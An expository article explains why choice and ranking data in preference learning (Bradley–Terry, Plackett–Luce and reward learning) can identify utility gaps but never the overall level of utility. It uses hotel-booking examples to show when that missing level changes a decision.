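# Why Preference Queries Alone Cannot Fix the Level of Utility

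## What does a preference query tell a learner?

Preference learning is the part of statistics and machine learning that uses people's choices to estimate what they want. Recommendation systems rely on it, as do developers who train language models on human judgements of the models' answers. The learner, the program that makes the estimates, collects answers to queries. A query is a question or an unprompted user request whose answer is a choice or a ranking, never a number.

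A hotel-booking site can show a regular customer, Ana, two hotels and ask which she would rather stay in. Ana can also state her preferences unprompted by typing "cheap and clean hotel". *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2026) uses this request as an example and treats it as a ranking of priorities, with price first and cleanliness second. Either way, the site learns an order. It will also need numbers to decide whether a much cheaper room makes up for being slightly dirtier.

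### Utility and noise

A utility is a number that stands for how good an option is for a particular person. In the simplest theory, the person always picks the option with the higher number. Cao and colleagues build utility up from objectives such as price and cleanliness. Each hotel has a score between 0 and 1 on every objective, Ana has a weight for every objective, and a hotel's utility is the sum of its scores multiplied by her weights. Her list of weights is her preference vector. Here are some invented numbers for two hotels, where a high price score means a cheap room:

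| Objective | Ana's weight | Garden Hotel | Station Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Cleanliness | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Location | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Breakfast | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Utility** | | **2** | **1** |

People sometimes change their answer when a query is repeated, whereas the simplest theory predicts that Ana would pick the Garden every time. In a European survey, *Disability weights for environmental noise-related health states*, participants compared health states in pairs and saw the same pair in their second and thirteenth questions. They repeated their choice with probability 0.78 when the two states came in the same order and 0.73 when the order was reversed. A Dutch study with a similar test, *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, found 0.741 and 0.727, respectively. Random answers would match half the time, so the answers carry information,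 but about a quarter of them changed on a second asking.

Some of this may be the observer's ignorance rather than the chooser's wavering. *Chapter 3 Utility-based Choice Theory*, a text on travel forecasting, gives the example of a commuter who travels to work differently when relatives are visiting. An analyst who doesn't know about the relatives sees inconsistent behaviour. Ana might likewise pick the Station Hotel one night because she has an early train.

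A random utility model covers both cases by adding noise to each option's utility:

$$U_i = u_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the utility that the learner wants to estimate, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise, meaning everything else that affects the choice. A person chooses the option with the highest total, as *Chapter 3 Static Discrete Choice Models* explains. Ana therefore picks the Garden when $2 + \varepsilon_G > 1 + \varepsilon_S$, or equivalently when $\varepsilon_S - \varepsilon_G < 1$. The probability that she does so depends on her utilities. Daniel McFadden, an economist who turned this idea into a practical statistical method, recalls in Access Magazine that he drew on work in psychology by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce.

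### From utilities to probabilities and back

The exact probability depends on the shape of the noise. The usual assumption is a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, drawn independently for each option. It has a convenient property: the difference between two such draws follows the logistic curve. That gives the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing A over B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

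The utility gap between the Garden and the Station is 1, so Ana chooses the Garden with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. If two hotels had equal utility, she would choose each half the time, and if the gap were 3, she would choose the better one with probability of about 0.95.

The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings by treating a ranking as repeated choice. The person picks a favourite from everything on offer, then a favourite from what remains, and so on. Cao and colleagues apply it to objectives instead of hotels, with the weights $c$ in the place of utilities. If a user names $m$ objectives in the order $S(1), \ldots, S(m)$, the probability of that list is

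$$P(S) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \frac{e^{c_{S(j)}}}{\sum_{k \,\in\, \text{not yet named}} e^{c_k}}$$

where the sum at step $j$ runs over every objective that the user has not named before that step. For "cheap and clean", with Ana's four weights, this comes to

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1.5}+e^{0.5}+e^{0}} \times \frac{e^{1.5}}{e^{1.5}+e^{0.5}+e^{0}} \approx 0.51 \times 0.63 \approx 0.32$$

When Ana names two priorities, she names cheap first and clean second about a third of the time. The reverse order has a probability of about 0.23. With two objectives and a single pick, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

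The model makes the fairly strong assumption that the weights driving Ana's requests also determine how much she enjoys her stay. Someone who cares a great deal about cleanliness, but takes it for granted and never mentions it, would violate this assumption.

The standard way for the program to learn utilities from answers is maximum likelihood, which finds the utilities that make the observed answers most probable. If Ana picks the Garden over the Station in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting utility gap is $\ln(73/27)$, or almost exactly 1, because that gap gives her a 0.73 probability of picking the Garden.

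Errors in the model carry over to the estimate. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats Bradley–Terry as a tractable approximation and notes that real preference labels also reflect fatigue, the wording of the instructions, and disagreement about values. These influences need not resemble independent Gumbel noise.

### What kind of number comes out

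The usual vocabulary for what one may do with the fitted numbers comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who introduced the scale types in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reprints a later table of his that lists the basic operation for each scale: greater or less for an ordinal scale, distance for an interval scale, and ratio for a ratio scale.

Suppose someone sorts the days of a week from coldest to warmest by feel. The result is an ordinal scale, which shows whether Tuesday was warmer than Monday but not by how much.

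A Celsius thermometer gives an interval scale, on which differences between readings can be compared. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30, and this stays true in Fahrenheit, where both rises are 18 degrees. But we can't meaningfully say that 20 degrees is twice as warm as 10, because the same two readings in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. The ratio changes because Celsius chose his zero for convenience and Fahrenheit's zero is at a different temperature.

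Length has a natural zero, so it is measured on a ratio scale. A two-metre bed is twice as long as a one-metre bed, whether we measure in metres or feet. With a ratio scale, we can answer all of the earlier questions, plus "how many times as much?" and "is there any at all?".

Velleman and Wilkinson object to this scheme in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. But it works well enough here, where we only need it to identify which questions have the same answer after a change of zero or unit.

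If Ana answered without any noise, the site would learn only the order in which she ranks the hotels. With noisy answers, how often she reverses herself shows how close two hotels are in utility, so the Bradley–Terry model recovers the gaps as well as the order, using the spread of the noise as the unit. The resulting utilities are on an interval scale, which has no natural zero.

### Why ask for choices at all?

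The site could ask Ana to score each hotel out of ten, but designers often don't ask for scores, mainly because people seem to find comparing easier. Zhao gives the example of a rater who has no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can say with confidence which of two answers is more accurate.

The best-controlled evidence on consistency comes from art experts. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings on five aesthetic dimensions, with five experts assigned to each category of painting. Each expert judged the same paintings both by scoring them from 1 to 5 and by comparing pairs. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured agreement between experts with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for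 scores. The experts made many more comparisons than scores (45,900 against 3,750), which alone might have explained the gap, but comparisons still produced higher agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring accuracy, which agreement alone doesn't establish. A language model wrote legal documents at three deliberately different levels of quality, and 51 lawyers either scored them against a checklist or compared them in pairs. The lawyers picked the better document in 66.9% of comparisons, while the checklist scores ranked the better one higher 54.2% of the time (with ties counted as half). Comparisons were also quicker, taking a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.73 for checklist scoring.

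However, the better documents tended to be longer. When Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths in a follow-up, they estimated that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. They do not call this a bias, since a thorough legal memo may well need to be long. It is still unclear how much of the lawyers' speed came from judging documents by their page count.

Smaller studies have found similar results. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) compared methods for judging computer-generated gestures. Reliability between raters was 0.77 for pairs and 0.62 for ratings. Pairs also took about six seconds less per page, but participants did not reliably prefer either method. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) reasonably argue that comparing can be harder when the items are long texts or videos, because the rater must keep two in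 mind, while a rating may take one click. They accept that most published findings favour comparisons. Comparing therefore seems easier for paintings and short clips, but this is less certain for hour-long videos.

The second reason is that a rater's use of the scale can drift. A rater has to map impressions onto numbers before seeing the full range of items, and *Adaptive comparison matrix*, a paper on psychological scaling, notes that this mapping can easily change from trial to trial. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), annotators marked items from research papers as annoying or not. One annotator applied the label to 5.6% of the recent items in one batch and to 10.0% in the next, labelled on a different day. The items came in random order, so the difference most likely came from a change in the annotator. The paper notes that such drift moves all groups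 of items together, so it affects differences between groups less than absolute rates.

Drift can also be impossible to detect from the scores. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reports that two human reviewers of the same AI agent differed by 0.77 standard deviations on average. The researchers could estimate that gap and correct for it. But if both reviewers had grown stricter at the same rate, the scores would have looked the same as if the agent had got worse.

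Comparisons avoid many of the problems with ratings because they depend only on the difference between two options. If Ana is in a generous mood and would add half a point to everything, both hotels gain the half point and her choice between them stays the same. She also has no scale to calibrate and no earlier scores to remember. But taking the difference removes anything the two hotels have in common, so a learner can't tell from her choice whether both are good or both are bad.

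### What the site does with the answers

The site has to recommend hotels while it learns, because it can't spend months asking questions first. The standard model of this situation is the bandit. In each round, the learner selects one of several options, called arms, and observes how that arm turned out, but not how the others would have done. For the booking site, the arms are hotels and a round is one recommendation.

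Regret measures failure as the total utility lost by not selecting the best arm in every round. If the site sends Ana to the Station Hotel on 30 nights out of 100 and to the Garden on the rest, each mistake loses $2 - 1 = 1$ unit of utility and the regret is 30. The most important thing about regret is how it grows. It grows more slowly as a learner's mistakes become rarer. If the site keeps making the same mistake at the same rate, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which means more experience isn't helping.

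Both formulas above depend only on differences between utilities, so adding the same constant to every utility leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. Differences are sometimes enough to choose between options. If the site has learned the utilities of the two hotels by asking Ana to compare them, the gap of 1 determines which to recommend tonight.

Ana's choices between hotels don't show whether she should book either of them when she could stay with a friend for free. That depends on the level of the utilities, meaning where the whole set sits on the number line, and her choices depend only on the differences between utilities. The level can even affect which hotel is better. A site that learns Ana's weights from requests like "cheap and clean" has to multiply those weights by each hotel's scores, and adding the same amount to every weight helps the hotel with the larger total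 score. Cao and colleagues prove that, for this reason, a bandit learner that receives only such requests can have regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

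## Why do choice answers leave the level of utility open?

Suppose one customer's utilities for three hotels are 1, 2 and 4, and another customer's are 11, 12 and 14. The second customer is 10 units better off wherever she stays. But under the Plackett–Luce model, the probabilities of picking each hotel first are about 0.042, 0.114 and 0.844 for both customers. A site therefore can't tell them apart from their choices alone, however much data it collects.

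Adding the same constant to every utility, here 10, does not change the probability of any answer. This property is called shift invariance.

### The constant cancels

To prove it for Plackett–Luce, add a constant $a$ to every utility. Exponentials turn addition into multiplication, so every term gains a factor of $e^a$, which then cancels:

$$\frac{e^{u_i+a}}{\sum_k e^{u_k+a}} = \frac{e^a\, e^{u_i}}{e^a \sum_k e^{u_k}} = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_k e^{u_k}}$$

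In the example, the shift multiplies the three exponentials (2.7, 7.4 and 54.6) and their total by about 22,026, so each hotel keeps its share. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), calls $e^{u_i}$ the strength of option $i$. The chance of picking an option is proportional to its strength, so only relative strengths matter.

A ranking is a series of such picks, and the factor cancels at each one. Both customers therefore rank the hotels from best to worst with probability $0.844 \times 0.731 \approx 0.617$. The same goes for priorities. Ana's weights on price, cleanliness, location and breakfast are 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. If each weight were 1 higher, she would still type "cheap and clean" with probability 0.32.

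None of this depends on Gumbel noise. In any random utility model, a person picks option $i$ when its total beats every other total:

$$u_i + \varepsilon_i > u_j + \varepsilon_j \quad \text{for all } j \neq i$$

Adding $a$ to both sides doesn't change whether the inequality holds, so for any given draw of the noise, the person picks the same option before and after the shift. If the distribution of the noise doesn't depend on the level, the choice probabilities are also the same. The proof requires no other assumption about the noise, which can be lopsided, larger for some hotels than others, or correlated between similar hotels.

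*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) covers a broad class of models in which the chance of preferring one item depends on the difference in quality. It notes that adding the same constant to every item's quality leaves these chances unchanged. The class includes Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model, which has normally distributed noise. The point is also familiar in travel forecasting, where *Chapter 3 Utility-based Choice Theory* teaches that utility has no absolute zero and only differences in utility matter.

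Richer answers often have the same limitation. Fang and colleagues describe extensions that allow ties but still depend on the utility difference, so letting Ana answer "no preference" wouldn't reveal the level. Shah and colleagues also analyse a format in which people give a number for how much better one item is than another. Those answers aren't queries in the sense used here, but they leave the level open too, because a number helps only if it measures something other than a difference.

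### Why more or better questions do not help

Statisticians say that data identify a quantity if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it. Choices do not identify the level, and this has nothing to do with sample size. The likelihood of a whole series of questions and answers is a product:

$$P(\text{series} \mid u) = \prod_t P(q_t \mid \text{earlier questions and answers}) \; P(y_t \mid q_t, u)$$

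Here $q_t$ is question number $t$ and $y_t$ is its answer. The first factor is the learner's rule for picking its next question. This rule can depend only on what the learner has seen, which doesn't include the utilities, so a shift in the utilities doesn't change it. The second factor is the probability of an answer, which a shift also leaves unchanged. The entire series of questions and answers is therefore equally likely under $u$ and $u + a$.

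The obvious ways to improve the questions don't fix the level of utility. Larger menus put more terms in the denominator, but adding a constant to every utility still multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels. Better question selection changes which comparisons Ana sees, but each answer still depends only on differences in utility. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) develops three rules for choosing the most useful next pair when teachers compare students' work. The rules aim for better rankings or clearer separation between items, both of which comparisons can provide.

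Longer rankings do help estimate the gaps. Cao and colleagues estimate the centred preference vector, which is the preference vector with its mean subtracted. Ana's weights have a mean of 1, so her centred vector is 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. They prove that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the total number of priorities a user has named. If Ana names two priorities per request instead of one, the error bound improves about as much as if she made twice as many requests. But with four objectives and weights of up to 2, the guarantee requires more than six million rounds, multiplied by the logarithm of the planned number of rounds. The result is therefore better evidence about the rate of learning than about how many requests a real site would need. No number of rounds recovers the mean that was subtracted.

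The curvature of the log-likelihood shows the same thing. Curvature measures how quickly the fit gets worse as an estimate moves away from its best value, so high curvature means a precise estimate. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, give the matrix of second derivatives for Bradley–Terry:

$$H = -\sum_{i<j} V_{ij}\; p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})\,(e_i - e_j)(e_i - e_j)^\top$$

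$V_{ij}$ is the number of times the person compared options $i$ and $j$, $p_{ij}$ is the probability that $i$ wins, and $e_i$ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position $i$. Adding the same constant to every utility moves the utilities in the direction $\mathbf{1} = (1, \ldots, 1)$. Since $(e_i - e_j)^\top \mathbf{1} = 1 - 1 = 0$, every term is zero in that direction, however many times the person compared each pair.

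For Ana's two hotels, with a true gap of 1, a hundred comparisons give a curvature of $100 \times 0.73 \times 0.27$, or about 20, with respect to the gap, so the standard error of the gap is about 0.23. Ten thousand comparisons reduce it to 0.023, but the curvature in the all-ones direction is zero in both cases.

A Bayesian learner doesn't escape this. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible utilities, and updates it after each answer. Write the utilities as a set of gaps $g$ and a level $\ell$, such as their mean. The likelihood depends only on $g$, so

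$$p(g, \ell \mid \text{answers}) \;\propto\; L(g)\; p(g)\; p(\ell \mid g)$$

The last factor is the prior belief about the level given the gaps, and it comes through untouched.

This can be easy to miss in a program's output, because the standard deviation of each hotel's utility falls as answers come in, even though the answers only give information about the gap between the two utilities. Suppose the prior for each hotel's utility is an independent normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Even unlimited answers would only reduce the standard deviation of the Garden's utility to about 7.1. The learner would then know the exact gap, but it would be as uncertain about the mean of the two utilities as it was at the start.

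Choice answers can still change the overall belief about the level if the prior links the level to the gaps. A site might know from satisfaction surveys that customers with strong preferences between hotels tend to be unhappier with all of them. Learning from Ana's choices that her gaps are large would then lower the site's estimate of her level. The link between gaps and level still comes from the surveys, and her choices only show which part of the survey results applies to her.

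### Options that nobody compares

Choice answers can leave more than one constant free. Suppose Ana has compared two hotels in Lisbon with each other and two in Oslo with each other, but never a Lisbon hotel with an Oslo one. Her answers put the Lisbon hotels 1 unit apart and the Oslo hotels 2 units apart. Utilities of 1 and 2 in Lisbon and 1 and 3 in Oslo fit these answers perfectly, but so do 1 and 2 in Lisbon and 101 and 103 in Oslo. Each city's utilities can be shifted by a separate constant, so her answers don't determine which of the four hotels is best.

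A comparison graph has a dot for each option and a line between any two options that the person has compared. If lines connect all the dots, directly or through other dots, the graph is connected and there is one free constant. Otherwise, each separate group has its own constant. With $n$ options in $k$ groups, choices identify $n - k$ independent utility gaps. For ten hotels in a connected graph, choices identify nine gaps, which are enough to calculate all 45 pairwise probabilities with the Bradley–Terry model.

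Shah and colleagues analyse the graph through a matrix called the Laplacian. Applied to a list of numbers $v$, one per option, it gives a weighted sum of squared differences:

$$\sum_{a<b} s_{ab}\,(v_a - v_b)^2$$

The weight $s_{ab}$ is the fraction of Ana's comparisons that set option $a$ against option $b$. The sum is zero when $v$ has the same value for all options, which is the ordinary shift. It is also zero when $v$ has one value for all Lisbon options and another for all Oslo options, because Ana never compares a Lisbon option with an Oslo option.

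Comparing one hotel from each city joins the two groups and leaves only one constant undetermined. If Ana makes that comparison only a few times, the estimate of the gap between the groups will be imprecise. Shah and colleagues' bound on the squared error grows as the Laplacian's second-smallest eigenvalue shrinks, and this eigenvalue is close to zero when only a few comparisons link two large groups.

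Staying for free in a friend's spare room is in a group by itself until Ana compares it with staying in a hotel. Raters who judge language models usually compare responses to the same prompt, so without further assumptions, the responses to each prompt form a separate group.

The estimates can also fail in a way that more data fixes. If Ana picks the Garden in every one of her first ten comparisons, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated gap grows, so no finite value is best. Wu and colleagues build on a condition of Ford's that rules this out. It requires that, however the options are divided into two groups, at least one option from each group has beaten an option from the other. Because Ana chooses noisily, she will eventually pick the Station, which makes the estimated gap finite but still leaves the level of utility open.

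### Level, scale and order

Ana's choices can leave more than the level of utility undetermined, depending on the noise and the options she chooses between. The table covers the case of a connected graph and unlimited answers.

| Answers | What they identify | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-free choices between options | Order | Size of the gaps, scale, level |
| Noisy choices, noise fully specified | Gaps | Level |
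| Noisy choices, noise of known shape but unknown size | Ratios of gaps | Scale, level |
| Noise-free choices between lotteries | Ratios of gaps | Scale, level |

The scale is the unit of utility. If Ana's gap were 2 instead of 1 and her noise were also twice as large, she would still pick the Garden with probability 0.73. The Bradley–Terry model uses the noise as its unit, and Shah and colleagues also assume that the size of the noise is known.

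That unit may differ between people. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models raters with limited attention, whose answers become closer to random even when the gap between options is large. The answers then reveal only the product of attention and gap. In a data set of perceptual comparisons, Xing found that the slope relating gaps to choices varied sixfold across evaluators. Two people with the same fitted gap may therefore not care equally about the difference.

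If attention is the same for every question, it only rescales the utilities, but attention that varies between questions can make the fitted ranking wrong. Xing constructs an example with three options in which the rater usually picks the better one in every pair, yet the Bradley–Terry fit ranks option B above the better option A. This happens because the rater's attention is ten times as high when comparing B with C as when comparing A with C. The error is in the gaps between utilities, so fixing the level wouldn't correct it.

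Noisy choices reveal the sizes of utility gaps, which noise-free choices hide, but Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that this relies heavily on the precise form of the noise. Under the logistic curve, the gap for a hotel that wins 95% of comparisons is about three times the gap for one that wins 73%. Under the normal curve of Thurstone's model, it is about 2.7 times as large. The two models roughly agree here, but they would disagree more about hotels that almost always win.

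Lotteries are a way to measure gaps without relying on noise. Take the customer with utilities of 1, 2 and 4, and offer her either the middle hotel for certain or a gamble that gives the best hotel with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. If she maximises expected utility, she is indifferent when

$$2 = 4p + 1(1-p)$$

which gives $p = 1/3$. So the gap from worst to middle is a third of the gap from worst to best. But the customer with utilities of 11, 12 and 14 is also indifferent at $p = 1/3$, and so is anyone with utilities of 10, 20 and 40. The probabilities in a gamble add up to 1, so a constant added to every outcome adds the same constant to every gamble. Skalse and colleagues cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's classic result that such choices are unaffected by a shift or a positive rescaling, and by no other change to the utilities.

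### Setting the mean to zero

A program that fits a Bradley–Terry model still has to print some numbers, so it needs a rule for choosing one set out of the infinitely many that fit equally well. Wu and colleagues describe two common rules: make the utilities sum to zero, or choose one option as a reference and set its utility to zero. A variant, used by the R package eba, makes the strengths sum to 1. For the three hotels, these give:

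| Rule | Hotel 1 | Hotel 2 | Hotel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities sum to zero | −1.33 | −0.33 | 1.67 |
| Hotel 1 is the reference | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Strengths sum to 1 (shown as utilities) | −3.17 | −2.17 | −0.17 |

The gaps between utilities are 1 and 2 in every row. Subtracting the same number from all three utilities converts one row into another, so the rows contain the same information. The printed level comes from the rule and would be the same for the customer with utilities of 11, 12 and 14.

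Each sign shows whether a hotel is above or below the average for this list, not whether the customer likes it. Hotel 2 is negative in the first row, but the customer might love it. The numbers also change with the list. If we add a fourth hotel with a utility of 9, the mean rises to 4 and Hotel 3 drops from 1.67 to 0, although the customer likes it as much as before.

Some programs set the level of utility implicitly. Fitting Bradley–Terry by plain gradient ascent raises the winner's utility after each comparison and lowers the loser's by the same amount, so the mean never changes. If every utility starts at zero, the final mean is zero, while starting them all at 50 gives a final mean of 50 and fits the answers equally well. A penalty on large utilities, which programmers often add to stabilise the estimates, also selects a level, but that level reflects the penalty rather than the customer.

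The choice of rule affects the error bars. Fixing a reference option's utility at zero removes its error bar and spreads its uncertainty to the other options. Wu and colleagues show that this can make every other option look poorly measured if the reference has been in few comparisons. They recommend making the utilities sum to zero instead, which they prove gives the smallest total variance. This is a good way to present the results, but the standard error of the gap between any two hotels is the same under every rule, and no rule's error bars include the uncertainty about the true level.

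### When a model appears to find the level

Some models give a definite level from choices alone because they include an assumption that rules out shifts. Ana's example already includes one, that a hotel's utility is the sum of its scores multiplied by her weights, with no constant added. If the site knows the scores and Ana compares enough different hotels, her comparisons can identify all four weights, including their mean, because each comparison depends on the weighted difference in scores. (Requests like "cheap and clean" can't do this because they rank the weights themselves.) The site can then calculate a utility of 2 for the Garden.

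That figure is correct only if a hotel scoring zero on every objective has a utility of zero. If Ana enjoys travelling and gains 10 units from any hotel stay, her comparisons and the fitted weights are the same, but the Garden's true utility is 12.

Noise that depends on the level of utility is a more interesting exception, because it breaks the invariance proof itself. Suppose people become less discriminating as options get better, and the size of the noise equals the average utility of the two hotels being compared. With utilities of 1 and 2, the customer picks the better hotel with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1/1.5})$, or 0.66. With utilities of 11 and 12, the probability is 0.52. The utility gap is 1 in both cases, but the choice probabilities differ, so the answers carry information about the level. In this model, the answers leave the scale open instead, because doubling all the utilities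 also doubles the noise and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

A single probability can't support that conclusion, since constant noise and a gap of 0.09 would also give 0.52. Comparing three hotels in pairs provides a partial check. The log-odds of a choice are the logarithm of the ratio between its probability and that of the alternative. Under Bradley–Terry they equal the utility gap, so the log-odds for the two smaller steps must add up to the log-odds for the large one. With utilities of 1, 2 and 4 and noise that grows with the level, the steps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 4 have log-odds of 0.67 each, which add up to 1.33, but the step from 1 to 4 has log-odds of 1.20.

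With enough answers, a mismatch like this would show that the standard model is wrong. It wouldn't show that the cause is noise that grows with the level, because attention that varies between questions also produces mismatches. Xing proves that comparison probabilities alone can't generally separate utility from attention and from default tendencies, such as favouring whichever option comes first. To infer the level from Ana's answers, the site would need to know how her noise depends on the level, which her choices alone don't establish.

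## When does the missing level change the decision?

The unknown constant cancels out when Ana chooses between hotels, but not when she chooses between a hotel and staying at home. A short calculation shows which other decisions it can affect.

### Adding up the weights

Suppose the value of each option $x$ is a weighted sum of the learned utilities, plus a part that the site already knows:

$$V(x) = k(x) + \sum_i w_i(x)\,u_i$$

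The weight $w_i(x)$ is how much of item $i$ the option contains, and $k(x)$ covers anything with a known value, such as doing nothing. If we add $a$ to every learned utility, the value becomes

$$V_a(x) = V(x) + a\,W(x), \qquad \text{where } W(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)$$

The lead of $x$ over $y$ therefore changes by $a\,(W(x) - W(y))$. If the two weight sums are equal, the lead is the same after every shift. If they differ, the lead disappears at

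$$a^* = -\frac{V(x) - V(y)}{W(x) - W(y)}$$

and $y$ is ahead on the other side of that point. Call an option a contender if it comes out best under some shift that the site can't rule out. The best option is safe from every such shift when all the contenders have the same weight sum, and it can change when they don't.

Partial knowledge of the level can be enough to settle the decision. If the site knows the level to within 3 units and two weight sums differ by 1, a shift within that range can't overturn a lead of more than 3.

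| Decision | Weight sums | Can a shift change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| One hotel or another | 1 and 1 | No |
| A gamble between hotels or a certain hotel | 1 and 1 | No |
| One pair of hotels or another pair | 2 and 2 | No |
| One hotel or a pair of hotels | 1 and 2 | Yes |
| A hotel or nothing | 1 and 0 | Yes |

Gambles between hotels pass the test because their probabilities add up to 1, but only if the site has learned the utility of every possible outcome. Suppose one customer has utilities of 1, 2 and 4 for three hotels, and another has utilities of 11, 12 and 14. The best hotel confirms 80% of requests, and rejection is worth 0. Requesting the best hotel is worth $0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$ to the first customer, who should choose it over the middle hotel, worth 2. It is worth $0.8 \times 14 = 11.2$ to the second customer, who should choose the middle hotel, worth 12. The two customers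 answer every query about hotels with the same probabilities, yet they should book differently. The request's weights on the hotels add up to only 0.8 because the remaining probability falls on rejection, which is outside the set of outcomes the site has learned.

Weight sums also differ when a site learns weights on objectives and the hotels' scores have different totals, or when one course of action lasts longer than another and yields more rewards.

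### The outside option

Suppose the outside option, which is to take nothing, has a value of 0. A customer with utilities of −2 and −1 for two hotels picks the better one with probability 0.73, and so does a customer with utilities of 1 and 2. Only the customer with positive utilities should book either hotel.

A site that has data only on these choices can't serve both customers well. If it books the better hotel with probability $p$, the customer who should stay at home loses $p$ units on average, and the customer who should travel loses $2(1-p)$. The larger of these average losses is smallest when they are equal, at $p = 2/3$, where either customer loses two thirds of a unit on average. More comparisons between the hotels don't reduce this loss.

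The relevant level is a hotel's utility relative to the outside option, whose value can change while the hotels' utilities stay the same. If Ana can stay with a friend on Tuesday but not on Wednesday, the site's conclusion that the Garden beats her alternative could be right for Wednesday but wrong for Tuesday.

Adding "neither" as an answer makes the outside option one of the compared items. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the customer with utilities of 1 and 2 picks "neither" with probability 0.09, while the customer with −2 and −1 picks it with probability 0.67, so the site can now tell them apart. But "neither" has to mean the same thing in the query as in the decision, and someone who clicks it while browsing may just want to see more hotels.

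### Matching the data to the task

Skalse and colleagues give a general version of this check for reward learning, in which a program infers a reward function from human data. A reward function assigns a number to every step a decision-maker could take.

They describe a data source as a function $f$ that turns a reward function into everything that unlimited data would reveal, such as the probability of every answer. A task is a function $g$ that turns a reward function into the desired output, such as the best option. The invariance partition of $f$ sorts reward functions into groups, with $R_1$ and $R_2$ in the same group exactly when $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$. The data can lead a learner to the right group but not to the right member of it. That is good enough for the task if

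$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2) \quad \text{for all } R_1, R_2$$

Skalse and colleagues write this as $f \leq g$ and say that $f$ is "no more ambiguous" than $g$. They also describe the groups by transformations, saying that data determine a reward function up to a set of transformations $T$ if two reward functions produce the same data exactly when a transformation in $T$ turns one into the other. To check whether a data source is sufficient for a task, we ask whether every transformation that leaves the data unchanged also leaves the task's result unchanged.

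Comparisons between hotels can't detect a shift, which adds the same constant to every hotel's utility. A shift doesn't affect which hotel is best, and neither does any other change that preserves the order. But it can affect whether to buy, because it can move the best hotel's utility from one side of zero to the other. The weight-sum test checks whether an undetectable change can alter a decision, in the special case where the change is a shift and the decision depends on a weighted sum of utilities.

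Processing the answers differently can't fix the problem either. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from a data source inherits its ambiguity. A site can turn comparisons into rankings, scores or a neural network's outputs, but the level will still be missing unless the site adds an assumption or other data.

Their result for comparisons concerns trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions. A person compares two trajectories by their returns, meaning the sum of rewards with each later step discounted by a further factor $\gamma$, and answers with logistic noise. Unlimited comparisons of this kind leave two things open. One is the reward for steps that can never occur, which is no surprise. The other is a transformation called $k$-initial potential shaping:

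$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ is the action and $s'$ is the next state. The function $\Phi$ assigns each state a number, which must equal $k$ for every possible starting state. When we add up the discounted rewards, the $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ from one step cancels the $-\Phi(s)$ from the next. Only the $-\Phi$ of the starting state remains, so every return falls by $k$.

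Skalse and colleagues also prove that, apart from changes to unreachable steps, this is the only way to lower every return by the same constant. Comparing whole trajectories therefore leaves the same shift undetermined as comparing hotels does. It also doesn't determine how a trajectory's return is spread over its steps, since $\Phi$ can take any value after the start.

The shift disappears if people also compare fragments of trajectories, including an empty one. An empty trajectory has a return of 0, so comparing it with a single step reveals that step's reward, much as a "neither" answer reveals whether a hotel is worth booking. Only the rewards for impossible steps then remain unknown. The result is strong in theory, but it requires people to judge a single step against nothing, and the noise in their judgments must have a known form.

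Many tasks don't need the level. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that gives the highest expected return, and potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Noisy comparisons of full trajectories are therefore enough to find an optimal policy. Noise-free comparisons can fail because they reveal only the order of the utilities. For example, utilities of 1, 2 and 4 have the same order as 1, 3.5 and 4. An even gamble between the best and worst options has an expected utility of 2.5 in both sets, but it beats the middle option only in the first.

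The guarantee applies to the environment in which people made the comparisons. If the site later starts advising customers on whether to cancel their trips, utilities that were good enough for ranking hotels may not be good enough for that. The purpose of the learning also matters. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a program must recover someone's true preferences if it is meant to understand that person, but not if it only imitates their behaviour.

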